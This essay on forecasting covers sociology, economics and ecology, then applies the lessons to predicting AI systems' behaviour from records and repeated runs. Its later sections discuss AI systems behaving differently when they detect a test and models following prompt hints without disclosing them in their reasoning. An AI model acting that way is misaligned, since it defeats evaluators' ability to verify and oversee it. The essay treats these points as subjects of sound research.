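The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether plentiful data could make up for weak theory. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. They gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training.

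The organisers scored 160 teams on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. They used

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors of the baseline),

which is the skill formula applied to squared errors, with a baseline that predicts the same average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for each of the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the baseline's, since the square root of 0.8 is 0.89.

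The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and a measurement of the outcome, or of something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries did only slightly better than this benchmark. They did poorly even though the unseen families came from the same study and the same years, so distribution shift could not explain the errors.

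Several explanations are possible. Important variables may have been missing, including everything that happened to the family while the child was between nine and 15. People may have answered survey questions inaccurately. The teams may have had data on too few families to learn how thousands of variables combine. Some of what happens to people may also be chance, which no survey could capture.

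Inaccurate reporting of the outcomes can't fully explain the low scores. Reporting errors would have to make up about four-fifths of the variation in recorded grades to limit even a perfect forecast of the true grades to a score of 0.2. Better algorithms probably wouldn't have helped much with the same data, because teams using different techniques made similar predictions and mostly misjudged the same families. Those shared errors may be due to unrecorded causes or to chance, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

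Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. That seems right for forecasts about individuals, but it has little bearing on forecasts about groups. If 6% of families are evicted, the share among 1,000 similar families will usually fall between 4.5% and 7.5%, even when nobody can predict which ones will be evicted.

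### Economics and shifting averages

*Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2005) describes a long record of failures by large economic models and notes that very simple forecasts, or "naive devices", have often done better. This is surprising at first, because the large models contain information about causes that the simple forecasts ignore.

Hendry argues, in a paper he marks as preliminary, that missing information does less harm than change. If a forecaster leaves out a cause whose influence on the outcome stays the same, her forecasts are less precise but still right on average. The serious failures come from what Hendry calls location shifts, in which the average of the thing being forecast moves to a new level while the model's forecasts stay centred on the old one.

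For example, suppose unemployment has averaged 5%, and a model expects half of any departure from that average to disappear by the next quarter. The average then shifts to 8%. Once unemployment reaches 8%, the model forecasts 6.5% for each of the next two quarters and is about 1.5 points too low both times. A forecaster who simply repeats the latest figure misses the shift when it happens, but is then right on average.

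The simple forecast's advantage comes from adapting quickly. But if the average stays at 5%, repeating the latest figure gives an error variance a third larger than the model's, because it carries every temporary fluctuation into the next forecast. Hendry recommends keeping the causal information in the large models while changing them so that they recover quickly from a shift.

According to Hendry, omitting a variable such as the anger of the shop's customers harms a forecast most when the variable's average shifts, because the forecast is then wrong in the same direction day after day.

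Hendry says that a stable correlation may be good enough for forecasting but not for policy. The classic argument for this is the Lucas critique, from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

The best-known case concerns inflation and unemployment. In past data, higher inflation often went with lower unemployment. One explanation is that firms mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products, and hired more workers. If a government raised inflation on purpose to create jobs, firms would come to expect it and stop making the mistake. A model that had forecast employment well for years under the old policy could therefore mispredict the effects of the new one.

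### The forecast trap

A model can also lead to bad decisions when nothing about the world has changed. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) simulates a manager who must set fishing levels for herring and striped bass while protecting cormorants. The manager can count the bass and cormorants, but not the herring that both eat. Model A predicts both counts accurately, but the best policy according to Model A achieves 38% of the possible benefit. Model B's predictions are much worse, but its policy achieves nearly all of the possible benefit.

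A simpler simulation with one species shows why. To harvest the most fish over the long run, a manager should keep the stock near the size at which it grows fastest (ignoring any preference for money now over money later). The manager therefore needs to know where growth peaks, whereas an accurate forecast requires the whole growth curve. A model that predicted half the true growth at every stock size would forecast badly but still lead to the right policy, because its growth would peak at the right stock size. A model that followed the true curve closely but put the peak at too small a stock would lead the manager to overfish.

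Learning from experience made the outcome worse. Boettiger started the manager with 99% confidence in the model that had the better policy, then updated that confidence with each year's fish count. After a single update, the manager was almost certain that the other model was right. Catches and fish stocks were both lower than if the manager had ignored the new data. Because they were as low as the manager's new preferred model predicted, the manager could not see the mistake from the record.

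Boettiger chose these simulations to show that the trap exists, and accepts that they can't show how common it is. Work on real data suggests that the conditions that create the trap are realistic. In an Ecological Forecasting Initiative abstract, Keller and colleagues describe several models of the Pacific lamprey, a fish of the Columbia River Basin, and the species around it. The data could not distinguish between the models, but the models implied very different management because they made different predictions for conditions outside the observed range.

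Boettiger's main remedy is to consider a wider set of models. A manager can also try an action that none of the models recommends, such as a temporary cut in fishing, to bring the population into a range where the favoured model may visibly fail. This has a drawback, and he does not claim that it is always worth it. A third option is a policy that does tolerably well under many models, even if it is not the best under any of them.

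### What a forecaster of AI systems can borrow

The easiest practice to borrow for AI forecasts is the weather service's routine of correcting a forecast as observations arrive. Suppose a developer predicts before release that its system will show some fault in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, with a standard deviation of 10. The first 50,000 conversations contain 20 cases, or 40 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 9. Combining the two with the data assimilation formula gives a rate of about 31 and a standard deviation of less than 7. This assumes that early users resemble later ones and that the developer's monitoring catches the fault. If the monitoring misses half the cases, the correction will still reduce the forecast's standard deviation but may make the forecast less accurate.

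A new model version can cause the kind of shift that Hendry describes. A long average over old versions is then misleading, and even "the same rate as last time" is a poor guide until the new version has produced some data. After that, a forecaster who gives heavy weight to the last few days will recover faster than one who relies on the whole history, but will make noisier forecasts in quiet periods.

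AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physics that meteorologists rely on. The equations for moving air will be the same next year, and a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, whereas users may change their behaviour after hearing a forecast. AI forecasters are closer to the ecologists who use averages for the date and the economists who use correlations, and should expect simple baselines to be hard to beat.

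Developers can measure how much an AI system's answers vary by chance by giving copies of the system the same request many times. Sociologists have no equivalent, since they cannot rerun a child's life from age nine. If the answers to each request are nearly always the same but a forecaster still predicts poorly which requests will cause trouble, she is missing a cause or using the known ones badly, and more work may improve the forecast. If the answers to a single request vary widely, she would do better to forecast how often it causes trouble.

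Repeated runs of an AI system form a kind of ensemble, and like other ensembles they usually leave out some of the uncertainty. A thousand answers to last month's requests show how much the system's behaviour varies on those requests, but they do not reflect uncertainty about what people will ask next month. A forecast based on them alone will give too narrow a range of outcomes.

The Lucas critique and the forecast trap both apply when a developer uses a forecast to choose between safeguards. Logs may show fewer unwanted deletions in conversations with a confirmation step ("Do you really want to delete this?"). But operators may have added the step mainly where users were already careful, and users who see it everywhere may start clicking through it. A model fitted to the logs could therefore predict next month's deletions well and still be wrong about the step's effect. Trying the step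 on a random half of conversations would give better evidence, and the developer should prefer the model that correctly predicts the difference between the two halves, even if another predicts the overall rate better.

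## What past behaviour can prove about behaviour in new situations

A forecaster with a complete record of a system's past behaviour may still be unable to predict what it will do when conditions change. Suppose the shop's assistant has correctly refused every refund that the shop's rules forbid. It may be checking each order against the rules, or it may be refusing refunds on any order more than a month old. If every forbidden request concerned an order older than that and every permitted request a newer one, both explanations fit the logs. But if the shop starts selling goods that customers can't return at all, only an assistant that checks the rules will refuse refunds on recent orders of those goods.

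Several causes can fit the same data, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer in this position can still prove about an agent that pursues a goal competently.

### Causal models and interventions

Their theory uses structural causal models. Such a model lists variables and gives a rule for calculating each one from other variables and from hidden influences, which the model describes only by their probabilities. In a medical model, for example, the rule for recovery might use the patient's treatment, blood pressure and unrecorded fitness.

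An intervention replaces the rule that determines one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other variables' rules unchanged. This differs from selecting the cases in which the variable happened to have that value. Patients with good blood pressure may recover well partly because they are fit. A drug that gives everyone the same blood pressure doesn't make anyone fitter, so patients who take it may recover less well than patients who had that blood pressure naturally. Someone who has observed only natural variation cannot tell how large the difference would be.

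In the earlier example of unwanted deletions, adding the confirmation step to every conversation would be an intervention in this sense.

### What the observer assumes

Bellot and colleagues suppose that the agent behaves as if it had a structural causal model, which they call its world model. They do not claim that anything inside the machine looks like a list of rules. They use "belief" to mean a probability that follows from the world model. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility, Y, is a score from 0 to 1 for how well things turn out.

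They also assume grounding, which they define as

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

V stands for all the variables, P_d for their real probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the agent's internal model. Grounding means that the agent is right about what follows from each of its decisions in the familiar setting, which is plausible if it learned there by trial and error. But grounding doesn't determine what the agent expects if somebody intervenes on another variable, and all the uncertainty in the theory comes from this.

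The observer knows the same probabilities from an unlimited record in which the agent has tried every decision, but cannot see the agent's internal model, so any model that fits the record is possible. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because no possible model makes it the best choice. The agent is strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the dangerous decision is the one ruled out.

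### Two internal models that fit every observation

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has the value 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. Patients fall into five equally common groups, which differ in hidden ways such as fitness. The observer sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment.

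The AI will then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows two internal models the AI might have, M and N. Each pair of answers shows whether a patient does well under treatment 0 and under treatment 1.

| Patient group | Natural blood pressure | Familiar setting (M and N agree) | Pressure fixed at 1, model M | Pressure fixed at 1, model N |
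|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who do well | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models match the record of the familiar setting in every respect, including success rates of 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1, so an AI with either model would choose treatment 1. Once the drug fixes blood pressure at 1, model M gives rates of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, and an AI using it would still choose treatment 1. Model N gives 0.8 and 0.4, so an AI using it would switch to treatment 0.

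The observer can calculate how much such models can differ. Groups 1 and 4 have a blood pressure of 1 anyway, so the drug changes nothing for them. Their outcomes alone put the overall success rate at 0.2 or more for treatment 0 and at 0.4 or more for treatment 1. The other 60% of patients have never had a blood pressure of 1, so an internal model can assign them any outcome. The expected success rate therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0, and between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1.

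To rule out treatment 0, the observer would have to show that treatment 1 is better under every possible model. In the worst case for treatment 1, which is model N, its success rate is 0.4 and that of treatment 0 is 0.8, a difference of −0.4. To rule out treatment 1, the observer would have to show the reverse, but in the worst case for treatment 0, its success rate is 0.2 and that of treatment 1 is 1.0, a difference of −0.8. Both differences are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record does narrow the possibilities a little, since without it both differences could be as low as −1.

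### When the record rules out a decision

Theorem 1 extends this calculation to any number of decisions and to agents that see some information about the case, called the context, before they decide. Suppose that an intervention fixes some condition and that the agent sees context c. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d, L is greater than H, where

L = s·q ÷ (q + 1 − p)

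H = (s*·q* + 1 − p*) ÷ (q* + 1 − p*).

Here p is the share of observed cases with decision d in which the condition already held, q is the share in which both the condition and the context held, and s is the average utility in those cases. The starred letters are the same quantities for d*. L is the lowest expected utility that d can have under any internal model that fits the record, and H is the highest that d* can have.

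The term 1 − p is the share of cases in which the observer has never seen the condition. In L, these cases add nothing to the numerator, as if they would all turn out as badly as possible. In H, the corresponding cases add the full 1 − p*, as if they would all turn out as well as possible. Both denominators include them because all these cases might show context c once the condition applies to everyone.

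If the agent sees no context, and the condition is equally common whatever the agent decides, the test simplifies to

s − s* > (1 − p) ÷ p.

The observed difference in average utility must exceed the odds against the condition, meaning the share of cases where it failed divided by the share where it held. A condition that held in 95% of the observed cases requires a difference of just over 0.05, while one that held in 60% requires a difference of more than 0.67. If the condition held in half of the cases or fewer, the required difference is at least 1, which is impossible to meet. More observations don't help if the condition holds in the same share of them.

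In the medical example, patients with a natural blood pressure of 1 do well half the time under treatment 0 and always under treatment 1. The observer could use that difference of 0.5 to rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of patients had a blood pressure of 1, but only 40% do.

Predictions are harder for a narrow context, so a forecast about everyone can be provable when a forecast about one group is not. Suppose 80% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and a quarter of those felt dizzy. The possible success rates for one treatment then span a range of 0.2 over all patients, but 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5, for dizzy patients. The range is wider for dizzy patients because the 20% whom the observer never saw with that blood pressure might all become dizzy.

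### More environments and vaguer changes

Observing an agent in several environments can tighten the bounds and never loosens them, provided that the agent is grounded in each environment. Suppose a new situation fixes two conditions, each of which held independently in 70% of past cases. Both held in only 49% of cases, so the observer could not rule anything out. If the observer also has a record from an environment where one of the conditions was already fixed, only the other has to occur naturally. It does so 70% of the time, and a difference in average utility of 0.43 is then enough to rule something out.

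By contrast, Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any behaviour, whatever the record contains, because the agent might interpret the information in any way.

In an intermediate case, the medical AI moves from mainly young patients to older ones, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. The observer and the AI both know this figure but not what causes it. The bounds become −0.55 and −1, which is looser than when the drug fixed everyone's blood pressure. The theorem for this case gives only a sufficient condition for predictability, so an agent that fails to meet it may still be predictable.

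According to these results, a system's behaviour is easier to predict if the developer tells it exactly what has changed than if the developer tells it that "conditions may differ", at least if the system reasons as the theory assumes.

### Beliefs about harm and fairness

An observer might also want to know whether an agent's decisions are fair according to its own internal model. Bellot and colleagues adopt a definition on which a decision is fair to a person if, under that model, the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Suppose a lender's AI makes a certain decision about women, and their average utility afterwards is 0.7. Under the AI's internal model, the same women's average utility as men could be anything from 0 to 1, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3.

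This range always includes zero, so the observer can never prove that the AI regards a decision as unfair. It is also always 1 wide, which rules out proving that the AI regards the decision as even roughly fair. The result depends on how fairness is defined, since the record does provide some information about direct discrimination, which is measured by comparing two groups while holding everything else fixed.

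Harm is somewhat easier to assess, because the record limits what a grounded agent can believe about it, though it doesn't settle the question. Under the paper's definition, a decision harms a patient who would have done better under a default alternative. If an observer knows only that 40% of patients do well under the default and 60% under a new treatment, the new treatment might harm nobody, or it might harm up to 40% of patients while helping an even larger share.

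In experiments too, some inner states are easier to infer from behaviour than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) used the language model Llama 3.1-8B to simulate agents with known motives and moral outlooks, then trained classifiers to infer both from the agents' behaviour. The classifiers identified motives almost perfectly in cases like those they had trained on, but identified moral outlooks at most 34.0% of the time. That maximum comes from one small model and its classifiers, so it isn't a general limit.

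### How much depends on the assumptions

No real AI system meets the assumptions exactly. Bellot and colleagues relax several of them and recalculate the medical example.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding and the right goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Internal probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
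| A substitute goal that usually agrees with the right one | −0.64 | −0.82 |

The second row comes from a random sample of slightly wrong internal models. Allowing the full error of 0.1 for each treatment gives bounds of −0.6 and −0.9, so the sampled figures are a little too favourable. In the third row, the AI pursues its own measure of health, which counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the intended measure does. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, both bounds fall to −1. The paper also covers an agent that ignores small differences in utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if L exceeds H by some margin.

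These relaxations cover systems that are almost competent and almost consistent. A language model that answers differently when a user rephrases the question may have no single internal model, and the bounds could then be wrong as well as too narrow. The theory also leaves out feedback, which matters wherever users react to what a system does. And an agent that has learned never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility, doesn't maximise utility as the theory requires, though such a rule might make the agent easier to predict.

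Some theoretical work supports the idea that capable agents have world models. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance requires a more accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Both results apply to agents that already perform well over a wide range of goals, and how closely today's deployed systems fit that description is an empirical question.

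The theorem also assumes that the agent takes the intervention into account, but many changes never reach a system's input. A language model with fixed parameters and settings that receives exactly the same text gives each answer with the same probability, whatever has changed in the world. An observer with a long record of its answers to that text can predict later answers without a theory of the model's beliefs, although those answers may have new consequences.

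Perhaps the most important reservation is that the bounds cover every internal model that fits the record, however strange. A forecaster rarely needs proof. If she thought model M nine times as likely as model N, and considered no others, she could give treatment 1 a probability of 90%. But she would have to base those probabilities on something other than the record, which both models fit equally well. Bellot and colleagues mention as a possible limitation that their results are not probabilistic. The theorem is therefore useful for judging what a developer may claim to have proved, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary forecasts will fail.

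### What more than a record can add

An observer can overcome this limit by knowing how the agent's internal model is built. Suppose the observer knows that, in the medical AI's model, nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. The AI must then expect patients whose blood pressure comes from the drug to do as well as those who have the same blood pressure naturally, with success rates of 0.5 for treatment 0 and 1.0 for treatment 1. Treatment 1 is the only choice left, so the AI is strongly predictable. The forecast depends on what the AI expects, so it isn't enough that nothing hidden affects both in real patients. The observer could tell the AI this fact, but would have to trust it to revise its model.

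One could also ask the system what it would do, but the paper does not use such answers because they may not match what the system actually does.

Observers can also create the new condition themselves. They could set the blood pressure of simulated patients to 1, run a copy of the medical AI and see what it chooses, without having to infer what it believes. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) recommends stress tests that vary an agent's role, goals, memory and partners to find which part of the system produces a behaviour. *Position* (2026) proposes testing an agent together with its environment, and examining its actions and strategy as well as its final results.

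Richens et al. and Cifuentes show that a questioner can recover an agent's world model from its choices. Cifuentes does so approximately, using only queries. The recovered model describes the environment in which the agent already performs well. Bellot et al. assume that model is accurate and ask what the agent expects after an intervention, so the recovered model will help with their problem only if it covers the intervention.

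Tests create another identification problem if the system behaves differently when something marks the situation as a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats two hypotheses about a system as indistinguishable if they give the same probabilities for everything a test can record. It proves that if behaviour may depend on any sign of testing, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that the system belongs to a class of systems that behave well under those tests. Some of these systems may behave badly elsewhere.

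This can happen even if the system isn't deceptive. It may have learned habits that work in the usual test format and fail outside it, and an observer couldn't distinguish this from a deliberate strategy using the tests alone. Like the bounds for the medical AI, the result concerns what is possible and gives no estimate of how common such systems are. A test that closely resembles real use contains fewer cues that could change the system's behaviour, but a developer would find it hard to prove that none remain.

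Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would require information beyond a system's inputs and outputs, such as what happens inside it. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried this with agents trained by trial and error. They predicted the agents' later actions in two ways, from the agents' internal computations and by simulating the agents in a learned model of their environment. Some agents formed explicit plans as part of their computation, and these plans were especially informative. Most deployed language models contain no separate plan that a forecaster can read, and the reasoning they write down may not determine their actions.

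Training data can also help, because they show which explanations the system had a chance to learn. If the shop's developer finds that the assistant's training examples included recent orders that the rules didn't allow it to refund, the explanation based on order age becomes much less likely. It remains possible, because a system can fail to learn from its training examples.

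## Laboratory experiments on starting states and hidden influences

The more a system's starting state determines its behaviour, the more a good description of that state helps a forecaster. Laboratory experiments on copies of a system can measure how far the starting state determines behaviour and how much accuracy a forecast loses when it leaves out a cause.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

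A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score, z, for every possible token. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The probability of token i is proportional to

exp(zᵢ ÷ T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes these to 66% and 34%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to 95%.

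One different token can change the rest of the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the shop's assistant begins its reply with "Yes" instead of "Unfortunately", it will probably promise a refund.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. If a computer kept four significant figures and added 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it would round back to 1,000 each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 1,001. Providers usually process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The tokens' scores then differ very slightly, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but near ties are more likely to occur somewhere in a long answer. A provider can reduce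 the effect by fixing the order of calculation. An outside forecaster does not know which other requests were in the batch, and so has to treat the effect as process error.

### Thirteen agents with the same start

Small differences can accumulate when an agent works for many hours. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents for 30 hours each from the same starting conditions, except for a random session code in each agent's initial text. Each agent consisted of the coding assistant Claude Code, the model Claude Opus 4.7 and a set of memory files. It controlled a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's conversation and restored the island but kept the agent's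 own notes.

The same broad kinds of activity recurred among the agents, which stacked cubes, climbed, laid out patterns on the ground, made up sports and tested the island's physics. Almost all found that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, and twelve of the thirteen recorded how to combine jumping and moving to get onto a platform.

The details varied much more. Eight agents reached the Spire, the highest point on the island, with first ascents ranging from hour 2 to hour 30. Four built a column of ten or more cubes. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into figures such as a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat.

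Someone who had watched twelve of these agents could have predicted the thirteenth's general activities fairly well, but could not have said confidently whether it would reach the Spire. Eight of the 13 agents reached it, but with so few runs, the true rate for agents like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 82%.

Much of the lasting variation seems to come from the agents' notes. Agent 12 recorded in its notes, as a verified fact, that jumping lifted it by only about two centimetres, and warned that "Climbing is a dead end". In terms of the ecological formula, a reset should make early deviations like this fade, but the software loaded the notes at the start of each hour, so the mistake lasted for the whole run.

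Cloos and colleagues tested the effect of the notes directly by deleting every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files, then running the edited and unedited versions five times on each of four one-hour tasks. Without its notes on making extra cubes, Agent 2 built two five-cube towers on average instead of six, while its results on the other tasks did not change. Agent 7's notes included a false claim that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and deleting this claim made the agent's tallest tower higher. Without its notes on throwing while jumping, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire.

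They also compared the thirteen agents with thirteen new ones whose memory files were empty. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-cube towers in an hour, compared with two of the new ones. But when asked to build a single tall tower, two experienced agents managed only four cubes, fewer than any of the new agents. Both groups used the same model, so a forecaster who recorded the model and its instructions but not the memory would have missed these differences.

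The starting conditions differed slightly because the simulation ran in real time, so a slow reply from the model could change what an agent encountered next. The agents could also find out the time of day, and one used it to play the hour hand of a clock made of cubes. The variation therefore reflects timing as well as the random choice of tokens. Deployed agents face the same kinds of variation, which makes the experiment more realistic for forecasting.

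### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents with much shorter instructions and without the file describing their personality, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is some evidence that the broad pattern doesn't depend on the exact wording, but five runs can detect only large effects. Even if the chance of reaching the Spire stayed at 8 in 13, all five agents would reach it about 9% of the time, and at most one would reach it about 8% of the time.

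Replacing the model and the coding assistant together made a more visible difference. Five agents built on GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's Codex, and five built on Kimi K2.6 and Kimi Code, took up a much narrower range of activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. Because both changed at once, the comparison can't show whether the model or the assistant caused the difference.

Measuring sensitivity to wording requires knowing how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. Suppose the shop's assistant promises a refund in 6 of 10 runs of one prompt and in 4 of 10 runs of a paraphrase. If the true rate were 50% for both, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. With 1,000 runs of each version, chance would almost never produce the same 60% to 40% gap. A test that runs each paraphrase only once cannot distinguish an effect of wording from random variation.

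### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of such models become more or less consistent as the reasoning gets longer. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Their term "error-incoherence" means variance as a share of the total error. They used several versions of this formula, with similar results. The simplest scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The example below applies it to three hypothetical versions of the shop's assistant that each answer the same yes-or-no question 100 times.

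| Right answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

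Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short runs of the same question. The longer runs had less consistent errors, although average accuracy was about the same. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions but does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Perhaps, on some questions, short arguments can plausibly lead to only one answer while long arguments can lead to several. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors somewhat more consistent. Unusually long reasoning is therefore better treated as a warning sign of inconsistent errors than as something developers should reduce.

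Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's definition of incoherence rates a model with very little variance and even less bias as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. The table shows the same problem, because the version that is right 99 times in 100 has the highest share. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that he trusts simple measurements of how errors change more than thought experiments about very capable systems.

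The criticism is right that the share alone is a weak measure of danger, since it leaves out how often the model fails and how bad the failures are. The criticism matters less for forecasting. If most of the error on long tasks is variance, one past run is a poor predictor of the next, and it is better to forecast a failure rate than the outcome of a single run.

### Forecasting a rerun from a single run

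Running every customer's question ten times would show which answers are stable, but few companies would pay for it. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, tested whether another model could get the same information from a single run. They gave it the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, and trained it to forecast how likely a rerun was to give the same answer and how much the answer depended on each part of the prompt.

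They first ran the target model ten times on each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If c of n usable runs gave a particular answer, the correct forecast for one of those runs was

(c − 1) ÷ (n − 1),

the share of the other runs that agreed with it. They then removed one part of the prompt, such as a piece of evidence, and ran the model ten more times. If the original answer's frequency fell from 90% to 30%, the importance of that part was (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ 0.9, or 0.67. Because random variation could swamp these measurements, they used only prompts for which at least 70% of the original runs gave the same answer.

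Levy and colleagues built the forecaster by copying the target model and training the copy further to make forecasts. They used two small target models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, and three kinds of question: checking claims against Wikipedia, logic puzzles, and mathematical word problems. They tested Qwen on only the first two because its mathematical reasoning was too long for their equipment.

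For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same material and forecast the same outcomes without special training. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a forecaster ordered all the cases correctly and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

| Target model and forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, same answer on a rerun | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
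| OLMo, importance of each part | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, same answer on a rerun | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, importance of each part | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The trained forecaster did better in every row and used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computing power. But on reruns of the Wikipedia questions with OLMo, it scored 0.58 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On mathematical problems, the forecaster's correlation for reruns was only 0.14.

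The comparison also favours the forecaster because it had been trained on thousands of labelled examples of the target model's behaviour, while the large models had seen none. The result is good evidence that such training helps, but it doesn't show that a small model would still outperform a large one given the same training.

Removing the written reasoning made forecasts of reruns much worse, with the correlation for OLMo falling from 0.57 to 0.32. The correlation for forecasts of how important each part of the prompt was fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, although the paper describes the loss as substantial for both forecasts. A forecaster can apparently judge which parts of the prompt matter almost as well from the prompt and answer alone as with the reasoning.

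In a related experiment, some prompts contained a hint about the answer, and the forecaster had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. The forecaster reached a correlation of 0.80 after further training for this task, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.77. Hints are a useful test of hidden influences because models often follow them without mentioning them in their reasoning.

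Forecasters predicted poorly on new kinds of question. When trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, they had correlations for reruns of 0.24, 0.12 and almost zero. Up to about 600 steps of further training on the new dataset raised these to between 0.19 and 0.54. A developer could do this training before launching a product, but not for a kind of request that nobody expected.

The scores probably understate the forecaster's accuracy somewhat, because ten runs give only a rough measure of the true rate. If an answer has an 80% chance of recurring, its frequency in nine other runs has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. But rank correlation does not measure calibration, so a forecaster could rank every case correctly while giving probabilities that were all far too high. That would matter to a company that sends answers to a human checker when their predicted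 stability falls below 80%. All these questions have short answers that are easy to compare, so the experiments do not show whether the method would work for unwanted behaviour such as deleting files.

### Do models notice tests, and does it change their behaviour?

A forecaster may describe the prompt, memory and settings perfectly and still leave out an important cause of a model's behaviour. The best-studied example is test awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro proved that test awareness can make good test results inconclusive, but only experiments can show whether models notice tests and act differently as a result.

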